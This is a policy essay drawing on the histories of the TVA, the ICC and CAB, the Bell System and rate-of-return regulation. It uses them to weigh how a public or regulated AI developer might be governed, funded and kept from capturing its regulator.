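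From 1940 to 1960, manufacturing employment grew 9.7 percentage points faster per decade in the TVA counties, and farm employment 11.9 points faster. Federal support was largest in these years, peaking at about 10% of a typical household's income. After 1960 the gains in farm jobs disappeared, but manufacturing employment still grew 3.2 points faster per decade until 2000. Comparisons with the rest of the South and the rest of the country gave similar results.

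Wages in manufacturing hardly changed, but family incomes seem to have risen because factory jobs paid more than farm jobs. Kline and Moretti estimate that the programme produced $23.8 billion in long-run national benefits at a cost of $17.3 billion. All of the net benefit came from the infrastructure itself, because losses elsewhere offset the further gains from factories clustering in the valley.

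These results support public investment in dams, roads and canals more than they support any particular form of corporation. They measure the combined effect of everything TVA did, so they can't show whether the valley would have done better if TVA had kept more of its original programme. Congress had intended households to benefit most, but Kline and Moretti cite Carl Kitchens, who found that residents served by TVA paid about as much for electricity as people elsewhere, while large manufacturers paid less.

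### A new board and new customers

In 2004 Congress replaced the three full-time directors with nine part-time directors who serve five-year terms. Five directors make a quorum. The board appoints a chief executive, approves the budget and sets electricity rates, which no state commission reviews.

President Trump dismissed two TVA directors in the spring of 2025, shortly after Tennessee's senators publicly complained that TVA was moving too slowly on nuclear power. That left four directors, one short of a quorum, and he dismissed another in June. Without a quorum, the board could continue existing operations but not make major new decisions. The Senate confirmed new members in December, and the board regained its quorum in January 2026. By August, Trump had appointed every member, according to *TVA may be 'tripling' down on fossil fuels* (Eggers, 2026).

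The new board is planning for much more electricity. In June, DiGangi (2026) reported in *TVA considers up to 26 GW of gas-fired generation* that demand was already exceeding TVA's main forecast. In August the board approved a long-term plan that could add up to 26 gigawatts of gas capacity by 2040. It also approved more than $13 billion of capital and maintenance spending through September 2029.

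Much of the new demand comes from data centres. Sales to them raised TVA's net income by $220 million, according to *Data center power sales drive $220M increase in TVA's net income* (DiGangi, 2026). In November TVA announced a $1.7 billion data centre deal under a new rate for very large customers (DiGangi, 2026, *TVA touts $1.7B data center deal under new large-load tariff*). It had also received a federal permit to build a small nuclear reactor, but had not decided whether to build it.

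Chelsea Barnes of Appalachian Voices, an environmental group, argues in *Years in the making, TVA’s long-term energy plan misses the mark* (Barnes, 2026) that politics and industry influenced TVA's long-term energy plan more than household customers did. However, Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. TVA Board Adopts Spending Plan, Commits to Shielding Smaller* reports that the board adopted a policy to protect smaller customers from the costs of serving large ones. The policy's success will depend on the rates the board sets.

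A federal court ruling gave TVA's critics stronger evidence in September. *TVA broke law in building Kingston gas plant, court ruling finds* (Eggers, 2026) reports that TVA had committed billions of dollars to gas infrastructure at Kingston years before it formally chose gas over solar power. The court found fundamental errors in TVA's environmental review. The order is sealed, and TVA plans to appeal.

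In November the board made Mike Skaggs, a nuclear power veteran, permanent chief executive. Everett (2026), in *Browns Ferry veteran Mike Skaggs named permanent CEO of TVA*, adds that Tom Rice, the chief financial officer, became president and took over daily operations. Skaggs still describes TVA's mission as energy, environmental stewardship and economic development, but nearly all of its revenue, more than $14 billion a year, comes from electricity.

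### An AI body with several missions

TVA's work narrowed partly because some of it was complete. It finished the navigation channel in 1945 and then only had to maintain it, while demand for electricity kept growing. Soil conservation and regional planning were unfinished, but those programmes shrank because they earned little and had weaker defenders. Public ownership removed the pressure to pay dividends, but TVA still had bonds to repay and customers to supply.

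A public AI developer charged with safety, public benefit and national strength would probably face the same problem. Selling access to models would bring in money, and military customers would bring money and urgency, as nuclear weapons work did for TVA, while safety research might bring in neither. If the developer earned $24 billion a year from a new model, a month's delay for more testing would cost it $2 billion. Its managers could calculate that cost exactly, but not the harm the delay might prevent.

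Congress could rank an AI developer's purposes by law, as it did for TVA's dams in 1935. That ranking still applies, and TVA lowers its reservoirs before the flood season even when the water could generate more valuable electricity later. An AI statute could forbid a release until the model had passed specified tests, even if the delay hurt commercial or military interests. This rule would be harder to apply than one about water levels because there is no agreed measure of AI safety. It would also have to cover internal use, or the riskiest work might move there, as TVA's growth moved from dams to coal.

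The safety work would also need its own funding. The TVA act requires payments to states and counties, now set at 5% of most power revenue, and these have continued long after appropriations for other work ended. Congress could similarly reserve a fixed share of an AI developer's revenue for safety research. Managers could still spend that money on work that mainly improved their products, so someone outside the company should decide which projects qualify.

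TVA's plants suggest that an outside regulator matters too. In 1985 TVA shut all five of its operating reactors because of safety problems, and it needed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's approval to restart them. The commission had not prevented the problems, but it could keep the reactors closed while TVA fixed them. TVA's coal ash ponds had no comparable federal regulator before the Kingston spill. A public AI developer should not have the final say on whether its own models are safe.

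If that regulator relied on AI companies to design its tests and supply its staff, it could end up in the position Selznick described, defending its partners' interests because it could not do its job without them.

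## The Interstate Commerce Commission and the Civil Aeronautics Board

The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) and the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) are the usual American examples of regulatory capture. Both agencies decided which companies could enter an industry, where they could operate and what they could charge. Congress later abolished both, although most airlines had fought to keep the CAB's controls, so the two agencies are evidence both for and against the theory of capture.

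### What the agencies controlled

Congress created the ICC in 1887, after the Supreme Court stopped states from regulating railroad rates on interstate journeys. *The Marasmus of the ICC* (Huntington, 1952) attributes the pressure for regulation to farmers and merchants, who complained of exorbitant and discriminatory rates. Railroads and courts hampered the commission for its first two decades. The Hepburn Act of 1906 then let it set maximum rates and barred railroads from owning the products they carried, an early form of structural separation.

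In 1920 Congress changed the ICC's job, requiring it to set rates that would earn the railroad industry as a whole a fair return. Congress also gave it power over minimum rates, new lines and the abandonment of old ones. It extended the ICC's authority to trucking in 1935 and inland shipping in 1940.

The airlines themselves asked for regulation. In the 1930s many small carriers were losing money and depended on government airmail contracts. The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 created the agency that became the CAB and gave it control over entry, routes, fares, subsidies and mergers. Levine, a former CAB lawyer, reports in *Does Airline Regulation Benefit the Consumer?* (1976) that a lawyer for the airlines' trade association drafted the law.

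The sixteen "trunk" airlines that already flew the main national routes could keep them. A newcomer had to show that "public convenience and necessity" required its service, and a trunk airline that wanted to enter a rival's route had to show that it would not harm the rival.

### Theories of capture

Huntington argued that an agency survives only while it has more political support than opposition. By the end of the First World War the ICC had stopped the railroads' worst abuses, so farmers and merchants lost interest in it. It turned to the railroads for support, and they defended it for decades. In 1950, for example, the president proposed nearly identical reorganisations of several commissions. Railroad witnesses dominated the hearings, and the Senate rejected the ICC's plan by 66 votes to 13 but let the plans for two other commissions stand.

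The best evidence in Huntington's article concerns trucks. In 1932 the ICC acknowledged that almost nobody wanted it to protect shippers from high trucking rates. The demand for regulation came chiefly from railroads, which wanted minimum rates so that trucks could not undercut them. The ICC endorsed regulation anyway. Most truckers opposed it at first, as did the main farm organisations and most industrial shippers.

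Bernstein (1955), in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission*, described this kind of history as a life cycle. A public campaign creates an agency, which first fights the industry, then loses support as the public loses interest, and in old age mainly protects the companies it regulates. The ICC fits this pattern fairly well, but the CAB doesn't, because the airlines wanted it from the start.

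In a 1971 article that offers an explanation for agencies like the CAB, the economist George Stigler argued that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". Stigler's reasoning, as ProMarket (2021) explains, is that a small group of producers can organise more easily than a large number of consumers. If a rule transfers $100 million a year from 50 million customers to ten companies, each company gains $10 million and has good reason to lobby for the rule, while each customer loses $2 and may never hear of it.

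Sam Peltzman made the theory less absolute in 1976. In his model, a politician sets a price *p* to maximise political support, *M*(*p*, *π*), which increases with the industry's profit, *π*, but falls as the price rises. Profit peaks at the price a monopolist would choose, so a slightly lower price costs the industry almost nothing and pleases consumers. The politician therefore settles on a price below the monopoly level, though usually above the competitive one. The industry gains less when consumers become angrier or better organised.

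Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), argue that scholars diagnose capture too easily. They would require a critic to explain what the public interest called for, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended and caused the move. The ICC's campaign to regulate trucks comes close to this standard, since railroad representatives helped draft the legislation. But many officials during the Depression sincerely believed competition was ruining transport. Capture is harder to show at the CAB because its policy hardly moved. Congress had told it to promote aviation, and it protected existing airlines from the beginning.

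In the same book, the historian William Novak disputes the history behind the theory. Americans worried about private interests corrupting government long before economists wrote about capture, and reformers created independent commissions partly as a remedy. The railroads' early resistance to the ICC supports Novak's account. It also suggests that an agency can be created to check corporate power and still lose its independence later.

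### Forty years without a new trunk airline

The CAB never admitted a new trunk airline. Mergers reduced the original sixteen to eleven by the late 1970s, even though passenger traffic had grown by roughly 15% a year since 1938. *How Airline Markets Work...Or Do They?* (Borenstein and Rose, 2013) reports that in 1958, 23 of the hundred busiest routes were effectively monopolies and another 57 were each controlled by two airlines.

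The CAB could keep a company out of a market without ruling on the merits of its application. In 1966 World Airways, a charter company, applied to fly across the country for $79. The CAB gave the application low priority, then dismissed it under a rule for applications that had gone three years without a hearing. World later applied again, proposing a fare of $89 when the usual fare was $174.

The CAB did not control flights within a single state, so economists could compare its fares with those on similar routes within California. In 1965 Levine found that the lowest fare between Boston and Washington was $24.65. Pacific Southwest Airlines used the same kind of modern aircraft and charged $11.43 between Los Angeles and San Francisco, a route only 59 miles shorter. By early 1976 a Californian could fly that route for $22.50, while the CAB's fare for the same flight was $44.

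William Jordan compared California with the Northeast more systematically and concluded that interstate fares in 1965 would have been 32% to 47% lower without the CAB, according to Reason (1973). Because Jordan had relatively few routes to compare, Theodore Keeler built a model of airline costs and applied it to 30 large markets across the country. The model predicted California's fares to within about 3% and estimated that the CAB's 1968 fares were 20% to nearly 100% above cost.

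California controlled air fares throughout this period, and from September 1965 it also controlled entry (La Mond 1976, *An Evaluation of Intrastate Airline Regulation in California*). Comparisons from before that date are therefore the cleanest test of restricting entry, and they still show a large difference.

High fares did not make the airlines especially profitable. Since they could not compete on price, they competed by adding flights, which left more seats empty. If a flight costs $5,000 however many people are aboard, a $100 fare covers the cost with 50 passengers, while a $70 fare requires 72. California's airlines filled more than 71% of their seats in the early 1960s, over 15 percentage points more than the trunk airlines. When the CAB raised fares to improve profits, airlines added flights and their costs rose too.

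Airlines kept innovating under the CAB, but its rules probably pushed them in an expensive direction. The CAB refused to let them charge less for flights on older, slower aircraft, so they bought new models quickly. Levine cites the DC-7, which cost 10% to 20% more to operate than its predecessor but could cross the country without stopping. Airlines had much less reason to invent a cheaper way to run an airline.

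### How officials ended the controls

Senator Edward Kennedy made airline regulation a national issue in 1975. *The American Airlines Industry and the Necessity of Deregulation* (Kennedy 1976) counts ten days of public hearings and 72 witnesses. In October 1975 President Ford sent Congress a bill to loosen the controls, and in 1976 the CAB's chairman, John Robson, began approving more discounts.

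Levine still thought fundamental reform was very unlikely. Airlines and aircraft manufacturers liked the system, regulators liked their jobs, and members of Congress could use the system to get flights for small towns. Consumers, who would gain most from reform, had learned to think that regulation protected them. This was essentially Stigler's argument, and the forecast proved wrong within three years.

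Alfred Kahn, an economist who had written a standard work on regulation, became the CAB's chairman in 1977 and relaxed its controls much further. Many airlines objected. Albert Casey, the president of American Airlines, argued in a debate in the magazine *Regulation* (1977) that the proposed law would merely regulate airlines differently, with a larger CAB staff and budget. But the industry's opposition divided, and Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in October 1978. The act phased out control of routes and fares and abolished the CAB by 1985.

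The ICC lasted longer than the CAB. Congress loosened the ICC's control of railroads and trucking in 1980, against the wishes of the main trucking association and the truckers' union. The ICC Termination Act of 1995 abolished the commission and gave its remaining railroad duties to a smaller Surface Transportation Board.

Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk's *The Politics of Deregulation* (1985) attributes these reforms largely to the actions of officials. Economists broadly agreed that the controls were wasteful, politicians in both parties saw an advantage in attacking them, and the commissions began reforming before Congress acted. Well-organised industries lost to a public that had hardly organised, which is strong evidence that regulatory capture is not inevitable.

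Defenders of the economic theory can reply that the airlines had less to lose than it seemed, because extra flights had consumed much of the benefit of high fares. Peltzman later argued that changes in economic interests helped bring about deregulation. In Weingast's (1978) model, producers dominate an agency while voters ignore it, but the agency can recover once politicians gain votes by helping the wider public. Inflation in the 1970s made voters care about prices. Borenstein and Rose find no single explanation entirely satisfactory, partly because Congress deregulated several very different industries at about the same time.

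### Fares, service and finances after 1978

Average fares per mile, adjusted for inflation, fell about as fast in the decade before deregulation (2.1% a year) as in the decade after it (2.0% a year), so the decline alone is weak evidence that deregulation lowered fares. A better comparison uses the CAB's last formula for setting fares, which the government has kept up to date. In 2011 actual fares were about 26% below those the formula would have set, which suggests that passengers saved some $31 billion that year.

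Borenstein and Rose show that this estimate is fragile. The formula assumes that planes are 55% full, but in 2011 they were 83% full. Adjusting for the fuller planes would eliminate the whole gain. However, the CAB's fares were a major reason that planes had flown half empty, so this adjustment probably gives regulation too much credit. Borenstein and Rose conclude that deregulation has likely benefited consumers, though nobody can say exactly how much.

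Airlines reorganised their routes around hubs, where passengers change planes, and this allowed more frequent flights. The number of domestic flights nearly doubled between 1984 and 2011. Planes also became more crowded, meals got worse, and delays increased as airports failed to keep up with traffic.

Forty-seven new airlines had joined the 23 established ones by 1984. Most of the newcomers soon failed or sold themselves to other airlines, and mergers reversed part of the early rise in competition. The industry's finances became extremely unstable, with a profit of nearly $5.4 billion in 1999 and a loss of more than $27 billion in 2005. Of the six largest airlines in 2011, only Southwest had never filed for bankruptcy. These failures hurt shareholders and workers, but other airlines generally replaced much of the lost service.

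### Aircraft safety under a separate agency

In 1958 Congress made a separate agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), responsible for certifying aircraft and deciding whether airlines could operate them safely, and left the CAB with economic regulation and accident investigation (California Public Utilities Commission, 1968). The CAB could not rely on the FAA's safety powers to protect other airlines from a cheap competitor. Levine describes a company that tried to avoid the CAB by selling cheap flights from Tijuana, Mexico, to Luxembourg. CAB officials hoped the FAA would stop the flights, but the FAA replied that it did not see how it could.

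Deregulation left the FAA's powers intact. Opponents nevertheless warned that price competition would make airlines cut corners. Oster (2012), in *Airline Safety After Deregulation*, compares the periods before and after:

| Type of airline and measure | 1970–78 | 1979–85 |
|---|---|---|
| Established airlines, fatal accidents per million departures | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Established airlines, passenger deaths per million boardings | 0.42 | 0.30 |
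| Commuter airlines, passenger deaths per million boardings | 2.65 | 1.27 |
| New airlines, passenger deaths per million boardings | None operating | 1.12 |

Safety had been improving for decades, so these figures do not show that deregulation made flying safer. *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data* lists 1.5 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 1960, 0.12 in 1975 and 0.04 in 2000. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991) found that accident rates after 1978 stayed close to the trend from 1955 to 1977.

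The new airlines are the main reason for doubt. In *Airline Safety* (1989), Arnold Barnett and Mary Higgins calculated that passengers on these airlines were twelve times as likely to die on a given flight as passengers on the established trunk airlines. They estimated that safety would have improved nearly twice as much without the new airlines. These estimates are uncertain because the nineteen new airlines had only three fatal accidents, each at a different airline. Rose also found that less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents, so the effect of profit rules on safety budgets is important too.

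The FAA tightened its rules on maintenance, training and pilot qualifications for commuter airlines in 1978, the same year that Congress ended the CAB's control of entry. The FAA had been working on the new rules since early in the decade. Congress could therefore make it easier to start an airline while the FAA raised safety requirements.

### Control of entry and safety tests for AI

An AI regulator could control entry as the CAB did, by asking whether the country needs another frontier developer. Established developers would then have a reason to argue that it does not, and the money and expertise to argue well. Alternatively, the regulator could set a safety test and let every company that passed enter the market. Established developers could still lobby to change the test, but the regulator could not reject a competitor because it would harm their profits.

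Jayapal's framework contains both kinds of control. Federal testing of high-risk systems resembles the FAA's work. Congress's vote on each company worth $1 billion or more is closer to the CAB's control of entry, since a member could oppose a safe newcomer to protect a developer in their own state or district. Congress could reduce that risk by limiting the grounds for refusal to safety and security.

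A safety test can favour large companies too. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) relates two examples from Peltzman: established companies can afford drug trials more easily than small ones, and the bank rules adopted after the 2008 crisis drove many smaller banks out of business. If testing a model cost $20 million, a developer with $50 billion in revenue could easily pay, but a start-up might be unable to. The government could base fees on revenue and apply the full test only to models with dangerous capabilities.

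The law would also need a remedy for delay. Otherwise, an AI regulator could defeat an application by delaying it, as the CAB did with World Airways' application. The law could let the applicant ask a court to order a decision while the model stayed unreleased. That would be better than approving the model automatically after a deadline, which would be reckless.

Limiting the number of frontier developers could also improve safety, since fewer companies might race less and would be easier to guard against theft. The higher risk on new airlines gives this argument some support. But a regulator could exclude careless companies by testing their security and safeguards directly, and a fixed limit would protect careless developers already in the market.

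### The capture charge against AI companies

Critics on the right and left now accuse AI companies of seeking regulation for their own benefit. In The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), the conservative commentator Erick Erickson writes that the airlines took control of the CAB, and he cites its forty years without a new trunk carrier as a warning. The history is arguably worse, because Congress wrote much of the protection the airlines wanted into the original law. Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat* makes a broader attack, calling even compulsory outside safety audits a "regulatory moat", a barrier that keeps competitors out.

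The law professor Zephyr Teachout objects mainly to AI companies' attempt to escape laws that would otherwise apply to them. In *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (Capitol Forum, 2026), she writes that they have asked for immunity from laws against collusion, a regulator that deals only with AI, and federal law that overrides state law. The railroads wanted something similar. They asked Congress to put all railroad regulation in the ICC, objected when the Justice Department raised antitrust concerns before the commission, and in 1948 won a law that let the ICC exempt their joint rate-setting from antitrust law.

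Supporters of regulation can accept much of this criticism and still want a regulator. Noah's *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026) argues that AI needs regulation but that the solution should not be left to Anthropic and OpenAI. Wheeler's *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* stresses that AI companies' decisions must serve the public interest. If companies can capture a public agency, they can presumably shape a private arrangement even more easily. Carpenter and Moss also warn that capture often weakens rules instead of multiplying them, so light regulation does not prove that an industry lacks influence.

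*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart 2026) calls on Congress to create a new expert agency. It argues that the government relies too much on laws written for other industries, and that AI is tied to cloud computing, search and other markets that the government never properly regulated. An agency that oversees several industries might depend less on any one of them, though Huntington found that the ICC remained a railroad agency even while it also oversaw trucks and barges. Overseeing more industries would help only if the agency also had secure funding and its own technical staff.

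A company's support for a rule is weak evidence of whether the rule is good. Better tests are whether the rule would keep out safe competitors or excuse the company from other laws. The proposed antitrust exemption is the hardest case. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse, but an agreement to delay dangerous models could make the public safer, even though it would restrict supply as a cartel does. Congress could let a public official approve a specific delay with a fixed end date, while leaving any agreement on prices or customers fully subject to antitrust law.

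## The Bell System as a regulated monopoly

The CAB shielded established airlines from newcomers, but those airlines still competed with one another. American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T) had very little competition for most of the twentieth century. Its group of companies, the Bell System, ran most of the country's telephones under public-utility regulation, and its research arm invented the transistor. Defenders of regulated monopoly usually cite that laboratory, while critics cite the inventions and competitors that AT&T kept off its network.

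### How AT&T got its monopoly

Alexander Graham Bell's patents protected AT&T until they began to expire in 1893. As competitors entered the market, AT&T's share fell from 95% in 1894 to 49% in 1907, while the number of telephones rose from 270,000 to about six million (Pai 2013, *Remarks of FCC Commissioner Ajit Pai at TechFreedom's Forum*). Theodore Vail, who became AT&T's president in 1907, wanted a single national system under one company. He bought independent telephone companies and a stake in Western Union, the main telegraph company.

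The Justice Department sued, and AT&T settled in December 1913 with a letter from a vice president, Nathan Kingsbury. AT&T promised to sell its Western Union shares, stop buying independent companies and connect the independents to its long-distance lines. Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance* adds that AT&T also wanted to avoid a government takeover. (The Post Office did run the telephones for a year from August 1918.)

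Pai considers the settlement an early case of regulatory capture. AT&T and the independents swapped territories until they rarely competed, and an independent that connected to AT&T's long-distance lines had to use them wherever it could. *100th Anniversary of the Kingsbury Commitment* is more favourable and treats the settlement as an early federal step towards making networks connect. Both views seem partly right. Connection made every telephone more useful, but it also removed much of the reason to build a second long-distance network.

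In 1921 Congress allowed telephone companies to merge if regulators approved. By 1934 the Interstate Commerce Commission had approved 271 of 274 acquisitions, according to History of Computer Communications.

The Communications Act of 1934 put interstate telephone service under a new regulator, the FCC. The act required fair charges and practices and banned unreasonable discrimination among customers. Carriers had to serve anyone who made a reasonable request, and the FCC could order them to extend their lines. State commissions regulated local rates. In exchange, AT&T could earn a regulated return and generally keep its monopoly.

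A little over a third of American households had a telephone in 1940, and about nine in ten had one by 1970. Rising incomes and federal loans to rural telephone companies explain part of this growth. Telephones had also spread very quickly during the earlier period of competition. Still, AT&T kept fairly well to its mission of universal service.

### Why a protected monopoly could pay for long research

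Bell Laboratories employed 6,000 people in 1950 and 15,000 in 1965. In 1947 its staff invented the transistor, a device that switches and amplifies electric current and that replaced bulky, unreliable vacuum tubes. They also developed the solar cell, the laser and the Unix operating system.

In 1948 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, published his theory of information. It included a formula for the highest rate, *C*, at which a noisy channel can carry data with almost no errors: *C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*), where *B* is the channel's bandwidth and *S*/*N* is the ratio of signal power to noise power. A line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise can therefore carry at most about 30,000 bits a second, however good the equipment. Engineers could use this limit to work out how much they could still improve a line. But AT&T couldn't patent a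 theorem, so a company that needed an advantage over competitors would have had little reason to fund the research.

AT&T could afford such work partly because regulators counted research as a cost of telephone service, so customers paid for it whether or not it succeeded. AT&T was also big enough to use almost anything its scientists found. With its 1965 operating revenue of $11 billion, a discovery that cut costs by 1% of revenue would have saved it $110 million a year, at least until regulators lowered its prices. A company a tenth of its size would have saved $11 million. Since nobody knew which branch of science would help telephones next, AT&T had reason to support many of them.

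The Bell System's research spending was not especially large. It stayed at 2% to 3% of revenue from 1966 to 1982, according to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017).

AT&T was also under little pressure to use its discoveries. In 1934 the FCC reported that the company owned or controlled 9,255 patents but used fewer than half of them. That year Clarence Hickman, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, developed an answering machine. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) recounts that AT&T's managers kept the machine secret because they feared that customers would make fewer calls if their conversations could be recorded.

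### Hush-A-Phone, Carterfone and MCI

AT&T's rules, which it filed with the FCC, let customers attach only equipment that the company supplied to their telephones. The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped onto the mouthpiece to keep people nearby from overhearing. Its maker had sold it since 1921, and more than 125,000 had gone into use. AT&T told customers and dealers that the rules prohibited it, and the maker complained to the FCC in December 1948.

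The FCC took seven years to decide. It found that the cup did no physical harm to the network but ruled for AT&T anyway, because the cup could make its user harder to understand. A federal appeals court overturned the decision in *Hush-a-phone Corporation and Harry C. Tuttle, Petitioners, v. United States of America* (Bazelon, 1956). Judge Bazelon pointed out that a caller could produce the same muffled sound by cupping a hand, and that the muffling affected only the two people talking. He also thought it unfair that AT&T could sell equipment until the FCC stopped it, while a competitor had to wait for the FCC's permission.

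The Carterfone connected a telephone call to a two-way radio. Thomas Carter's company sold about 3,500 of them between 1959 and 1966, and AT&T warned customers not to use them. AT&T argued that it needed absolute control over every part of the telephone system because it was responsible for the whole. The FCC rejected this argument in *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (Johnson, 1968). It ruled that AT&T could ban devices that actually caused harm and could set reasonable technical standards, but could not ban harmless devices along with harmful ones.

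AT&T then wrote new rules, and competitors complained to the FCC that these still barred even harmless signalling units if customers supplied their own. History of Computer Communications reports that state regulators studied 1,523 cases in 1973 and concluded that customers' equipment had made service worse. But their data came from AT&T, which hoped to reverse the Carterfone decision. The FCC eventually let customers plug in any equipment that met published standards.

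In 1969, the FCC allowed MCI, a small company, to build long-distance microwave links for business customers. MCI needed local lines to reach those customers, and the established carriers refused to provide them. AT&T had a serious argument against such competition, because regulators had set some long-distance prices high to keep local prices low, and a newcomer could take the profitable routes without serving the customers who were expensive to serve. But price control also gave AT&T a reason to exclude competitors. Regulators held down its earnings on local calls, so it could gain more by using its local network to protect its less tightly regulated businesses.

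### The free patents of 1956

The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1949 to separate it from Western Electric, the subsidiary that made nearly all its equipment. The Defense Department opposed this because it depended on Bell Laboratories, which had worked on radar during the war and later ran a nuclear weapons laboratory. In January 1956 AT&T agreed to a much milder consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to stay out of businesses other than telecommunications. It also had to license its existing patents free to almost anyone, and later ones for reasonable royalties.

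The decree freed 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all unexpired American patents. To measure its effect, Watzinger and colleagues counted how often other companies' new patents cited the Bell patents. They compared 4,533 older Bell patents with 70,180 patents from other companies that had the same publication year, technical field and number of earlier citations. Both groups were cited at similar rates until 1954, when AT&T proposed compulsory licensing. From 1955 to 1960, other companies cited the average Bell patent about 0.135 times a year, 17% more than the estimated 0.115 without the decree.

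Young, small companies and individual inventors increased their citations by 32%, and everyone else by about 6%. Four large companies that already had patent agreements with AT&T showed no increase, which makes it less likely that Bell's fields were simply becoming more popular. The American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021) estimates that the additional patents were worth up to $5.8 billion. This is an upper bound because the method assumes that nobody would have made these inventions without the free licences.

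Almost all of the increase came from outside telecommunications, as Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) also concluded in the published version of the study. AT&T's telephone companies still bought their equipment from Western Electric, so competitors could now copy Bell designs but had few customers for them.

AT&T had already licensed the transistor more openly in 1952, while the lawsuit was pending. A company could pay $25,000 in advance royalties and send its engineers to learn how to make transistors. Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021), in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, estimate that citations to the transistor patents then rose by about 135% compared with similar patents. The estimate rests on only 72 transistor patents, and no other invention of the time is a close match. Still, citations did not rise further when the decree cut royalties to zero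 in 1956, so access and training seem to have mattered more than price.

### What happened after the break-up

In 1974 the Justice Department sued AT&T again, this time for using its local networks to shut out competing equipment makers and long-distance companies. AT&T settled in 1982 and gave up its local telephone companies on January 1, 1984. Seven new regional companies had to give all long-distance carriers equal access and could not manufacture equipment. The former Bell companies bought 92% of their equipment from Western Electric in 1982 and 58% in 1986.

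Watzinger and Schnitzer compared 232 narrow technical fields in which Bell had often patented with 6,144 related fields in which it had not. Patenting followed similar trends in both sets before 1982. From 1982 to 1990, American inventors filed about 1,065 more patents a year in Bell's fields than expected from the related fields, an increase of 19% (95% confidence interval: 7% to 31%). Companies that already held patents accounted for most of the increase, so AT&T had apparently been holding back capable competitors as well as start-ups.

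The companies that succeeded the Bell System filed about 107 fewer patents a year than expected, a drop of 24%. But their output of highly cited patents rose by about 16 a year. This part of the study is less certain, because nobody can observe what an undivided AT&T would have done. For the total number of patents, the study used a weighted mixture of IBM, Kodak and General Electric to stand in for the undivided company.

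The results are strong evidence against the idea that innovation in telecommunications needed a monopoly. They can't show whether the break-up prevented another advance in basic research like information theory, because such research can take decades to become useful, the study ends in 1990, and patent counts don't include theorems.

### Safety research at a protected AI developer

A protected AI developer would probably spend more on some kinds of safety research, because it could recover the cost from its customers and no competitor could win them over by skipping the work. But AT&T mostly paid for research that might improve its own business, and it moved its research towards telecommunications after the 1956 decree confined the company to that industry. An AI developer would likewise have good reason to study why its models make mistakes that customers dislike. It would have much less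 reason to look for evidence that a profitable model should never be released, and its managers might suppress such evidence, as AT&T's managers suppressed the answering machine.

The Bell System's history also gives little reason to expect voluntary sharing. Some AT&T engineers wanted to license the transistor widely because they expected to learn from other companies' improvements, but historians also attribute the generous terms to the antitrust suit. A charter that protected an AI developer from antitrust law as well as from competitors would remove that pressure, so Congress would need to replace it with a duty to share. The armed forces might also come to depend on the developer and oppose any later attempt to break it up, as the Defense Department opposed breaking up AT&T in the 1949 and 1974 cases.

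### Compulsory licensing of safety methods

Congress could require each AI developer, as a condition of its charter, to license its safety methods to the others. These might include tests for dangerous abilities, ways of detecting deception and techniques for protecting models from theft. A patent licence alone would do little, because much of this knowledge is in unpublished code and in what the developers' engineers know. The transistor courses are a better model. The charter could also require a developer to hand over working code and train other developers' staff.

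The licences could carry fees. Suppose one developer spends $100 million on a method for catching deceptive models. If five developers share the cost, each pays $20 million instead of spending $100 million on its own method. Fees would also give a developer some reason to keep inventing. AT&T kept up its research after losing its patent royalties, but its telephone customers were paying for that research. A company in a competitive market might cut back.

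The hardest question would be what counts as a safety method. Training that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful, so developers would try to classify their best techniques as commercial secrets. Some methods are also easier to evade once attackers know the details. A regulator would have to settle disputed cases and could limit licences for sensitive methods to developers with good security.

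Licensing would work best among frontier developers, because each can apply a method to its own models without anyone's permission. Independent testers and makers of monitoring software would be in the position of Western Electric's competitors after 1956. They would have the right to use a method but no way to reach the models, so they would also need a right of access. A rule based on Carterfone would be a starting point. It would require a developer to admit any outside tool that met published security standards, unless the developer could show that the tool was harmful. If a tool could remove a model's safeguards, the toolmaker should instead have to show that it was not harmful.

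## How rate-of-return regulation affects investment and safety spending

AT&T could charge its research to telephone customers because regulators let it recover its costs and earn a return on its capital. Under the same rules, an AI developer would earn a return on the computers it buys but would only recover what it pays its safety staff, so spending on computers would be more profitable.

### The revenue formula

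A regulator first works out how much a company may collect from its customers in a year:

Allowed revenue = *E* + *D* + *T* + *sB*

*E* is operating expenses, such as wages, fuel and rent. *D* is depreciation, the share of the cost of long-lived assets that the company charges to that year, and *T* is taxes. *B* is the rate base, which is what the company has invested in assets that serve its customers, minus the depreciation it has already charged. The allowed rate of return, *s*, usually averages the interest on the company's debt and the return that the regulator thinks shareholders need. (Courts have rules about how low it can go.)

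Suppose an electricity company has $400 million of operating expenses, $50 million of depreciation, $30 million of taxes and a rate base of $1 billion. Lenders supplied half of the capital at 6%, and the regulator allows shareholders 10% on the other half, so the allowed rate of return, *s*, is 8%. The company may collect $400 million + $50 million + $30 million + $80 million = $560 million. If it sells 5 billion kilowatt-hours, the price is 11.2 cents each.

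If this company spends another $10 million a year on inspectors, it can eventually collect another $10 million, but it earns no profit on that spending. If it instead spends $10 million on a substation, it recovers the cost through depreciation and also earns $800,000 in the first year.

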